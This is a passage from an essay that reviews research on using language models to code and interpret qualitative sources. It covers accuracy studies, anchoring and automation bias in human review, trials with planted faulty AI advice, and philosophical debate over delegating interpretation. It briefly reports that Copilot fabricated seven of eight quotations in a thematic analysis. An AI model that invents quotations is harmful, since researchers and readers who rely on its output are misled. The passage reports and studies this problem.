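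The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5 per cent right. The majority vote of the human annotators got 86.2 per cent, and the better half of them averaged 78.5 per cent. Only one person beat the model, with 95.7 per cent. Older language is not always an obstacle. Hartmann also cites a study in which GPT-5 labelled more than 140,000 lines from a historical corpus of American English and matched the researchers' own labels 98 to 99 per cent of the time.

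Hartmann removed the comments in which "they" was completely ambiguous. That was reasonable for a test with an answer key, but interpretive researchers often care most about such cases. Hartmann cites earlier work in which models, when asked who a pronoun referred to, named somebody even if the sentence left it open. The human annotators' notes on difficult cases exposed inconsistencies in Hartmann's categories that a table of correct answers would not have shown.

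*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) tests interpretation more fairly, because it does not assume that the human coders were right. Five LLM systems and three trained people applied 72 codes to messages from schoolteachers, and an expert compared their work without knowing who had produced it. The expert's preferences split 51.5 to 48.5 per cent between people and models, which could easily be chance. On several codes, the expert preferred the model's reading even though the people agreed with each other, perhaps because the people all tended to code too cautiously.

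Models did better on 12 of the 72 codes, while 15 needed human expertise. These results depend on the expert's judgement, but like those of Nakamura and colleagues, they are evidence against treating human labels as the truth.

### When the model chooses the categories

Models tend to do worse when they have to invent the categories than when they are given them. *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) compared the two tasks on a transcript of four medical students discussing a teaching tool. Three people had developed 49 codes for it. Given those codes, GPT-4o agreed with the human coding on 96 per cent of 2,352 decisions.

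That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never applied any code would have scored 95 per cent. The human coders applied codes 122 times, and GPT-4o found 94 of these. It also applied codes 57 times where the human coders had not, which was 38 per cent of its total. It tended to read too much into a speaker's tone and to treat features the students wished for as ones they had experienced. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, averaged a respectable 0.71.

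The November 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 137 codes of its own. Two of the human coders judged that 31 per cent matched a human code, 26 per cent were reasonable alternatives and 42 per cent were unreasonable. The model missed 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those about clinical skills and about how the tool differed from a real clinic. The two judges had helped to write the human codes and knew which codes came from the model, so they may have been harsh.

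*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) calls the same contrast between given and invented categories the clearest pattern in the published research. The type of theme also matters. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a 2026 review, cites a study of Japanese interviews in which GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80 per cent of descriptive themes but only about 30 per cent of culturally nuanced ones. Matching a reference list is an imperfect test. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025) found that some models came closer to the reference codes but received lower ratings from experts.

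*Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) sets out four levels of meaning that an analysis can reach. At the descriptive level, an analyst of the ingenious-theory letter reports that the writer praises the theory and mentions an unexplained case. At the categorical level, the analyst files the letter under "praise with reservations". At the interpretive level, the analyst argues that the praise is a polite refusal to be convinced. At the theoretical level, the analyst brings in outside ideas, for example about how patronage governed dissent among scientists.

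A separate scale describes the kind of model an analysis builds. It starts with a fixed set of themes, then moves to a sequence of stages, a chain of causes, and finally a system with feedback. Pi and colleagues placed 300 items from qualitative research on both scales. Most existing LLM systems for qualitative research fell at the lower levels of both, producing summaries and themes with little interpretation or explanation.

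The map records what people have built, which may be much less than the models can do. It still matters for outsourcing, because a historian who accepts a list of themes as the finished analysis has stopped at the second level. Pi and colleagues also argue that each level needs its own standard. A description must be faithful to the source, whereas an interpretation needs reasons and has to hold up against other readings.

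### Where experts disagree

Disagreement among specialists over a passage shows other researchers that the passage is ambiguous. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models are unsure about the same things as experts. Six experts read 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes and worries, and marked the most prominent values in each from a list of 58. Kostina and colleagues then grouped these values into ten broad types, such as security, and used a majority vote to settle the top three types for each interview. Agreement among the experts was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39.

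Four open-weight models from late 2024 to mid-2025 ranked the ten types for the same interviews, under several different prompts. The best, a version of Qwen3, scored close to what individual experts did when Kostina and colleagues compared each expert with the rest. But all four models chose security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues say the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, or may be biased by their training.

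They then compared the values on which each model changed its answer from prompt to prompt with the values on which the experts disagreed. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen3 and lower for the other models. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 also varied less between prompts than the experts did among themselves. A researcher who rephrases the question and gets the same answer could therefore be wrong to conclude that the matter is settled.

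Changing a prompt is only a rough substitute for asking another person, and 12 interviews are a small sample. The models were also small enough to run on a university's own machines, so a leading 2026 model might track the experts' doubts better.

### What a checkable answer changes

Models did best on tasks with an agreed answer, such as the pronoun test. But having an answer to check against didn't make them reliable. They did badly on summaries, which anyone can compare with the original, and on the Rohingya interviews, which had a written codebook. This is partly because those tests used older models, from between 2023 and early 2025, while the pronoun test used one from 2026. GPT-5.5's difficulties with seventeenth-century books suggest that age is not the whole explanation.

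The main benefit of a checkable answer is that somebody can find its errors. Ashwin and colleagues found the bias by comparing the model's output with their sociologists' labels, and Peters and Chin-Yee could point to the missing doses. Running generated software can reveal some bugs, but subtler ones may remain, as Kansa (2026) notes in *Archaeology in the AI Era*.

When there is no agreed answer, a low score is hard to interpret. The model's reading may be wrong, may include something the people missed, or may be one of several good readings. The low agreement on culturally nuanced themes therefore does not prove that models cannot interpret, and the blind test is some evidence that they can. The results support using a model for tasks on which the researcher has measured its errors with similar material, but they give much less support for accepting its themes or readings on the grounds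 that it did well at dates or pronouns.

### Fewer errors can be harder to find

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to find. Suppose the historian checks 30 letters chosen at random. If the model mislabels one letter in ten, the historian has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. If it mislabels one in 100, the chance is 26 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the historian would have to read about 300 letters, which would take 75 hours.

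Rare errors can also be concentrated, like the false labels in circle B. One error in 100 means ten errors in the whole collection. Suppose the collection contains 40 polite refusals, and all ten errors are polite refusals that the model labelled as praise. The model is then 99 per cent accurate overall but wrong about a quarter of the letters that matter most to a study of courteous dissent.

The remaining errors are also likely to look more reasonable. In the medical students' transcript, GPT-4o failed to apply the code "history taking" to a remark containing the words "history-taking", an error that anyone checking the passage would notice. A stronger model rarely makes such errors. Its mistakes are more likely to be readings that a competent person could hold, such as taking "enthusiast" as a compliment. To recognise a mistake of this kind, the historian needs to know the period and read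 the letter with the other meaning in mind.

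## Why human review often fails to catch errors

Researchers often try to catch a model's mistakes by putting a "human in the loop", a person who reviews each output before anyone relies on it. The historian might see each letter on a screen beside the model's label, and click to accept or change the label. After approving 1,000 labels, the historian may feel they have judged every letter. In experiments, people who review suggestions this way accept many that they would not have thought of themselves, including wrong ones.

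### Accepting a label or choosing one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medical decision-making. Someone with this bias may act on bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgement, and it does not depend on trusting a machine. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter et al., 2024) cites research in which an initial piece of information influenced judges' sentencing decisions. A historian who distrusts the model may therefore still find the label it suggests hard to put aside.

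Reviewing a label also takes different thinking from choosing one. A historian labeling a letter from scratch has to work out what the writer was doing and weigh several answers, while a historian reviewing a label only has to look for a reason to object. An ambiguous letter gives no decisive reason to object to either label.

Suppose again that 100 of the letters could reasonably be labeled either critical or not critical. A careful reviewer could accept the model's labels whether all of these letters were marked critical or none were. Neither choice would be a mistake by the reviewer, but the result would differ by 10 percentage points depending on which labels the model produced.

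### An experiment with suggested tags

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect of suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from group conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination held in New York in 2022. The workers chose from 20 tags, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

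One group worked without help. Three other groups saw tags that GPT-4 had chosen. One of these groups saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another in a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

Unaided workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted workers also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided workers, so they were still paying attention.

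The majority chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's proposed tags when people worked unaided, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they saw the suggestions in any of the three formats. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, which fits anchoring better than a special trust in AI.

The shift would have changed a finding about why people got vaccinated. Majorities of unaided workers applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives. Workers who saw the plain list of suggestions applied it to 19, tying it for second place.

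Schroeder and colleagues compared the groups with each other and not with an expert's answers, so they could measure the model's influence on the tags but not whether it made them better or worse. A suggestion may be a useful reminder, since a newcomer choosing from 20 tags can easily overlook one.

Checking agreement between annotators, which researchers generally take as a sign of reliability, would not have helped. The five unaided workers unanimously chose only 8 per cent of GPT-4's proposed tags, but the figure rose to 38 per cent when the form highlighted the tags in advance. Agreement rose because the workers had all seen the same suggestions.

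### A model marked against its own answers

Developers and researchers often score a model by comparing its output with human labels. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against the unaided workers' tags and got an average F1 of 0.47. The same output scored 0.79 against the tags of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions in a list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The largest rise was for the tag "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. The scores rose because the models' suggestions had influenced the workers' tags, even though neither model had improved.

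In circle B, the model finds 90 of the 100 critical letters and wrongly labels 60 others critical, which gives it an F1 of 0.72. Suppose the historian reviews all 500 labels and corrects one mistake in five. That removes 12 of the 60 false labels and restores 2 of the 10 missed letters. The model's F1 against the reviewed labels is then 0.95. In the reviewed labels, 28 per cent of the letters are critical, close to the model's 30 per cent and well above the true 20.

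Statistical correction with human labels would also fail if the human labelers started from the model's labels, because this would remove most of the difference between the two sets of labels that the correction needs.

### Four policy specialists

Crowdworkers have little reason to defend their own reading of a stranger's remark. Choi and colleagues had earlier run a much smaller study in which four specialists in international policy analysed interviews about AI policy in India.

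In the first stage, two specialists listed the topics in four interviews without help, while the other two started from 22 topics that GPT-4 had proposed. The unaided pair finished with 27 topics. The assisted pair finished with 12, mostly by merging or deleting the model's topics instead of adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of these matched nothing on the model's list, including policing and surveillance, which took up little of the interviews but which the specialists insisted on keeping.

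In the second stage, each specialist assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs in two new interviews, one without help and the other with the model's suggestions. Their average agreement with the model (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Unlike the crowdworkers, they also worked faster with suggestions, going from 96 to 225 words a minute.

Four people are too few to show how strongly suggestions influence specialists in general. The paper reports a very small p-value, but the calculation treats 176 paragraphs as independent evidence when they came from only four readers. The effect also varied between readers. One had a kappa of 0.60 without suggestions and 0.62 with them, while another went from 0.29 to 0.84.

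### When the advice is wrong

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether people reject bad advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people tried puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

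Participants with access to the assistant, a version of GPT-4o, could consult it on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved in two of the three studies.

| Group | No assistant | Correct advice available | Faulty advice available |
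|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

People in Study 1 opened the chat with the assistant for only about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93 per cent of the time and faulty advice 80 per cent of the time. Average confidence was 77 per cent among people with access to the assistant and 65 per cent among those without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

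The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because some of these people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. In the fairer comparison, with the unaided group, faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If the assistant affected only people who opened the chat, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic, but stays in charge of the problem. They list "epistemic outsourcing" as a related idea, citing a 2016 work by Lynch.

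### Time, money and trust

In Study 2, half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered unaided accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Among people who used the chat at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent with correct advice and from 20 to 12 per cent with faulty advice. People who had correct advice and a time limit still did much better than people who had neither. After opening the chat, people followed faulty advice about as often with the limit as without it.

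In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the faulty advice they looked at, compared with 20 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. But they also solved more puzzles unaided, so faulty advice still left them 19 points below their unaided score. The other group scored 12 points lower with faulty advice than unaided, though chance could explain the difference between the two drops. Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the study cannot show which helped.

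People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. Across three studies, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one. In Study 2, taken alone, neither trait predicted whether people followed the advice.

### What following an answer can reveal

Shaw and Nave count anyone who consulted the assistant and gave its wrong answer as surrendering. That count can include people who stopped thinking, people who read the explanation and found it convincing, and people who had already reached the tempting answer on their own.

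*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes sustained criticism of the Cognitive Reflection Test and proposes a new measure that avoids its overused items. Overuse matters because someone who already knows that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 5 cents does not have to resist answering 10.

Deferring to a good assistant is also often sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Based on the Study 1 figures, access to the assistant would raise average accuracy if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. If it was right 95 per cent of the time and people used it in the same way, they would solve about 69 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 46 per cent unaided. But a reviewer's job is to catch the other 5 per cent, and people who consulted the assistant in Study 1 followed four out of five of its wrong answers.

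The second and third studies reproduced the main result of the first. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the idea of surrender to explain why students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, but it did not rerun the experiment. A closer parallel is a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

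### Doctors and faulty diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

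Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

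Professional knowledge and training in AI therefore did not prevent the harm. They may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists with different levels of experience rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, from 81 to 25 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced, so experience gave only some protection. A strong language model would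 give the historian far more than ten good answers before the first bad one.

Experts can also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75 per cent of studies on the topic, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate, and that highly trained experts did so most. A historian can likewise dismiss a correct reading because a machine proposed it.

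### Judging first

One remedy is for the historian to read a letter and record a label before seeing the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of this order. Seventy doctors in the United States diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some saw the model's analysis first, while others gave their own diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise.

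Doctors scored 75 per cent before seeing any AI output, 82 per cent after seeing it and revising their answers, and 85 per cent if they saw the AI output first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

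This is weak evidence against judging first, because the trial tested only the model's ordinary output, with no planted errors. The model scored nearly 90 per cent working alone, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The researchers suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes first, which would help people when the advice is good but harm them when it is bad.

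Having the doctors answer first also made it possible to measure how their answers changed after they saw the AI's analysis. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial also showed that a model's second opinion may not be independent. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model's analysis then resembled theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first. Telling the model to disregard the doctor's answers did not always work. A historian who wants an independent label should therefore keep their own reading out of the prompt.

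Suppose the historian labels 100 letters from circle B, with reasons, before seeing the labels that the model produced separately. At the earlier error rates, the two sets differ on 14 letters. In 12 the model has probably mistaken a quotation for criticism, and in 2 it has missed a complaint. The historian can reread all 14 with both labels, whereas a reviewer who corrects one mistake in five would have changed about 3. Labeling the letters first will not expose a mistake that the historian and the model share, such as both taking a polite refusal for praise.

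### Reviewers, explanations and warnings

Adding reviewers may not help if they decide by majority vote. Suppose five people each have an independent one-in-five chance of catching a wrong label. A majority would overturn it only about 6 per cent of the time, less often than one reviewer alone. At least one of the five would object 67 per cent of the time, so it is better to recheck every label that anyone questions. In practice the reviewers would probably miss many of the same errors, which would lower the 67 per cent.

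A model's explanations are an unreliable safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or several alternative labels instead of a single set. They did not test this. However, a reviewer who sees both "critical" and "courteous praise" has to choose between them.

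### From puzzles to the archive

None of these experiments studied scholars interpreting sources they had chosen themselves. The specialists in *The LLM Effect* came closest, but there were only four. Historians usually know far more about the letters they study than a crowdworker knows about a stranger's vaccination decision. They can compare a remark with what the same person wrote a month later, and they must defend the result under their own names. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less anchored.

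The historian's position is also harder because ambiguous letters have no answer key, so nobody can provide the feedback that some participants got in Study 3. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

For some letters, the best answer may be that the evidence is inconclusive. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A historian who sees a firm label beside every letter may therefore record fewer doubts than one who starts with a blank form.

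Suggestions will probably influence historians too, since they influenced crowdworkers, policy specialists and doctors, but the sizes of these effects are unlikely to carry over. The strength of the influence will also depend on the stage of the work. A historian approving the seven-hundredth label late in the afternoon is in much the same position as the crowdworkers. The same historian is much better able to reject a wrong label on the ten letters quoted in the article, having read them many times and argued about them with colleagues.

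## Whether interpretation may be delegated

Suppose a future model could read the 1,000 letters as well as any specialist. The historian would have few mistakes to catch, so careless reviewing would do much less harm. Philosophers and qualitative researchers disagree about whether the historian could then accept the model's interpretation of a letter on trust. Some of their arguments rest on the mistakes models make today, and others would apply even to a model that made none.

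### Relying on other people's reasons

The case for delegating interpretation starts from how much people already delegate. A historian who cannot follow the theory's mathematics might ask a mathematician whether its central proof has a gap, be told that it does, and believe this without being able to explain why. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that this is rational. If you have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for a claim, then you have good reasons to believe the claim too. Working through the proof alone would often be less rational, because an amateur is more likely to get it wrong. Experts also depend on each other this way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment.

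Philosophers dispute whether a model can take the expert's place in this argument. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (Marinov, 2026) summarises several of their answers. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) hold that full expertise requires understanding as well as correct answers, so they allow AI systems only partial expertise, though they add that a person and an AI system working well together might sometimes count as an authority. Hauswald (2025) accepts that a model cannot testify in the usual sense, since it neither believes its output nor consciously communicates it. But if there are reliable signs that the model gets things right in its field, Hauswald would still call it an epistemic authority, meaning a source that less competent people have reason to trust. Majszak and Sartori likewise judge a system by its reliability and do not think that being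 a machine disqualifies it.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that widening the definition of "authority" helps anyone decide when to rely on a model. Bell suggests treating the model like a human informant, then checking whether the comparison holds in the respects that matter. The historian could ask what they would want to know about a research assistant they had never met, such as how often the assistant had been right before. The comparison fails in some respects because a model's abilities are more uneven than an assistant's.

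Hardwig's argument extends to models if "has good reasons" can be replaced by "is usually right about this kind of question", and for many purposes it can. The historian's check of 100 transcribed dates, for example, is evidence of how often the model transcribes dates correctly.

That evidence is much harder to get for the ingenious-theory letter. Suppose one model reads it as praise and another as a polite refusal. Hauswald treats this as a version of an older problem, how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 2001 that the novice could look at the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, what other experts think, and how qualified judges rate them. Without an answer key, the historian has no record of how well the models have done on readings of this kind. Asking more models may not help much either,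 because models with overlapping training data can make the same mistakes, as Marinov notes.

Suppose two models each give the wrong yes-or-no label to 10 letters in 100. If their mistakes are independent, they are right about 99 per cent of the time when they agree. If 8 of the 10 mistakes are the same for both models, they agree on 96 letters and label 88 of those correctly, or 92 per cent, which is barely better than the 90 per cent that either model achieves alone.

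Historians trust colleagues' readings that cannot be checked against a known answer, partly because other specialists have challenged those colleagues' earlier published readings and some have held up. A model could earn trust in the same way if specialists examined its readings as rigorously as they examine each other's. Until they have done so for material like these letters, Hardwig's argument gives the historian much better grounds for accepting the model's dates than its readings.

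The historian's readers, in turn, believe that the second circle was hostile because they think the historian has good reasons for saying so. If the historian has only the model's label, and nobody has tested the model on courteous dissent, the readers are relying on reasons that no one has examined. Hardwig's 99 physicists were better placed, because each part of the experiment had someone on the team who could answer for it.

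### Right answers that nobody understands

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) uses this point to argue that reliability is not enough. Hila combines two theories of what justifies a belief. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. According to internalism, the believer needs access to the reasons for the belief. Someone who has those reasons and can judge how good they are has what Hila calls reflective knowledge.

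Commuters who cross a bridge rely on engineers, and the engineers rely on equations that they may never have proved. Hila accepts all of this, since nobody has time to check everything. But somebody had to understand the proofs, and engineers have to be able to revise a building standard when new evidence shows that it is wrong. The argument against leaving such work to models then goes roughly as follows:

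1. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people by reliable routes.
2. Those routes stay reliable, and knowledge grows, because people in each field understand the reasons for its claims and can correct them.
3. Language models reliably pass on what people have already worked out, but have no access to the reasons that make it well founded.
4. The more reliable the models are, the less incentive people have to work through the reasons themselves.
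5. If people in every field rely on models instead of understanding their own subject, there will be fewer people who can find errors or improve what is known.

Hila adds that later models would then have less well-reasoned material to learn from.

The third premise is the weakest. Models have proved mathematical conjectures that no person had managed to prove, so they do more than pass on finished human reasoning. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (*Synthese*, 2026) offers some support for Hila's picture. It describes "overshadowing", in which a model repeats a familiar answer even after a small change to the question has made that answer nonsense, because the answer is so common in human writing. This is a real problem for anyone studying an unusual letter, but it is a weakness of particular models, and the same paper predicts that models will catch up with people on another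 of its tests.

Hila could drop the third premise and keep most of the argument. Suppose a model produces a correct proof and no mathematician reads it. Mathematicians can use the theorem, but none can say which assumption to relax for a related problem. A better model might answer that too. Hila's worry would then be that people in the field can no longer tell which questions to ask or whether an answer fits them.

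The fourth premise is an empirical prediction that Hila does not test. Students were found to have retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, which fits the prediction, though students and working scholars have different reasons to learn. Hila also describes how the prediction could fail. If reliable knowledge stopped growing because too few people were reasoning for themselves, the shortage would give people a new incentive to do so.

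Hila considers whether better explanations of how models work would solve the problem. They would let people evaluate a model's decisions, but people would still have to take the trouble. The proposed remedies are therefore mostly about habits and rules:

- Individuals should learn what a language model is, and put understanding a subject ahead of getting a quick result.
- Institutions such as libraries should publish guidance and encourage people to approve of good uses and disapprove of bad ones.
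- Organisations could prohibit harmful uses, developers could build models that steer users towards learning, and legislators could restrict use in sensitive settings such as schools. Hila advises caution about legislation.

A reliabilist can reasonably reply that nobody needs to understand how their eyes distinguish colours to know that a letter has a red seal. Suppose that 900 of the letters have a clear answer, and that the historian would mislabel 70 of them after three months of reading, while the model would mislabel 20. Requiring the historian to understand every label would then mean accepting 50 more false ones. Hila values understanding largely because it helps people correct errors and discover more, and a reliabilist can value it for the same reason. On this view, a field should keep enough people who understand it to maintain and improve its methods, and everyone else may use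 whichever methods work best.

The reliabilist's reply depends on knowing how reliable the model is for the letter in question. A model can be right about 99 per cent of all letters but only 75 per cent of polite refusals, and it is not obvious which figure applies to a given letter. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because one can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and each description can give a different success rate. Choosing the useful description here requires knowing that polite refusals exist and are hard to recognise. The reliabilist therefore needs a historian who understands the period, even if the historian does not read every letter.

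*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) reaches a similar position without deciding whether models understand anything. It accepts that their text is meaningful, but argues that an assertion gains authority when someone interprets it and checks it against evidence. The danger is that the text has the definitions, qualifications and counterarguments of finished scholarship, although possibly nobody has interpreted or checked it.

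Hila's view gives the historian a reasonable way to divide the labour. The historian can rely on others for the mathematics and on tested software for the transcription. But they need to understand the reasons behind any claim about what counted as criticism in the two circles, because that is the subject of the article and other scholars will rely on the historian for it.

### The case against any use

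Some qualitative researchers go much further than Hila. In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries argue that the tools have no place in this kind of work. Two of the lead signatories, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis, a method of finding patterns of meaning in material such as interviews. Researchers who use it treat their own point of view as a resource rather than trying to remove it. A former nurse who studies interviews with nurses, for example, would draw on her experience and reflect on how it shaped what she noticed.

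A blog post about the statement (Glessmer, 2026) lists the signatories' three reasons: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content. The signatories describe the last reason as more ethical than methodological, but think researchers should not separate it from the other two.

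The claim that a model cannot make meaning could be a prediction about performance, for example that it will miss irony or find only superficial themes. Researchers can test that prediction, and the signatories have some evidence for it. In an earlier paper, Jowsey and other colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot to carry out thematic analyses of five published datasets. One contained interviews and focus groups with 12 parents and 21 practitioners about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents. It fabricated seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

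In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) replies that the test was badly designed because the researchers gave Copilot a whole dataset and asked for every stage of the analysis in one prompt. De Paoli reanalysed the parenting data with GPT-4o, giving it one interview at a time and separating the stages. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners, many of which resembled the original researchers' themes. De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotations against the transcripts and found them all, though four left out some words.

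This is good evidence that a model can do better than the first result. It does not show that the procedure alone made the difference, because De Paoli also used a different system more than a year later. De Paoli matched the themes by comparing their names and some descriptions, without independent judges. Finding no fabrications in a sample of 21 is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 13 per cent. In one case, the model had joined two parts of a remark without marking the gap, so the quotation was a sentence nobody had said. De Paoli does not think the model did better than the original researchers.

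Several other common objections concern current tools. Beltoft and Galke (2025) report that qualitative researchers see general-purpose chatbots as biased, opaque, hard to reproduce and bad for privacy. A model that runs on the researcher's own computer already avoids some of these problems. De Paoli also quotes Nguyen and Welch (2025), who argue that the models' limitations follow from their basic design and that no technical improvement will remove them. This argument applies only to machines with that design, and a different kind might not have the same limits.

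The signatories may also be making a claim about what reflexive analysis is, which no test of a model's output could refute. If reflexive analysis is by definition a researcher's reflection on their own engagement with the data, then a model's themes are not reflexive analysis, however good they are. Glessmer quotes Braun and Clarke as rejecting the idea that coding can ever be accurate, because coding is inherently interpretive. On their view, a more accurate model would be no improvement, since there is no correct coding to match.

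De Paoli answers this by borrowing from Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave. De Paoli similarly asks whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. That is useful to know, but it addresses a different question. Readers who want to know what the former nurse came to see in those interviews cannot learn it from equally good themes from another source.

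Still, the definition shows only that nobody should present a model's themes as the researcher's own reflexive analysis. The signatories go further and reject generative AI in every phase, including initial coding. That position requires an additional empirical premise, such as that any use of a model displaces the researcher's reflection. The experiments on suggested tags support this premise for researchers who see the model's codes before forming their own. They provide much less evidence about researchers who write an interpretation first and then ask a model for passages that might contradict it.

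In *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) share much of the signatories' philosophy but do not accept the ban. They agree that meaning arises from researchers' engagement with their data, and that a model has no position of its own to reflect on. They therefore treat the model's output as more material for the researcher to interpret, including any cultural assumptions it may have absorbed from its training data.

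Most of the published replies oppose rejecting generative AI completely. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, endorses the concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but denies that they justify rejecting every use. Greenhalgh would instead ask who has authority over the interpretation and distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* points out that "generative AI" covers many models, some of which scholars can run and adjust themselves, and suggests using them to find alternative readings and cases that do not fit. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that complete rejection could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. This risk is a reason to keep studying the tools, but it does not show that they suit reflexive work.

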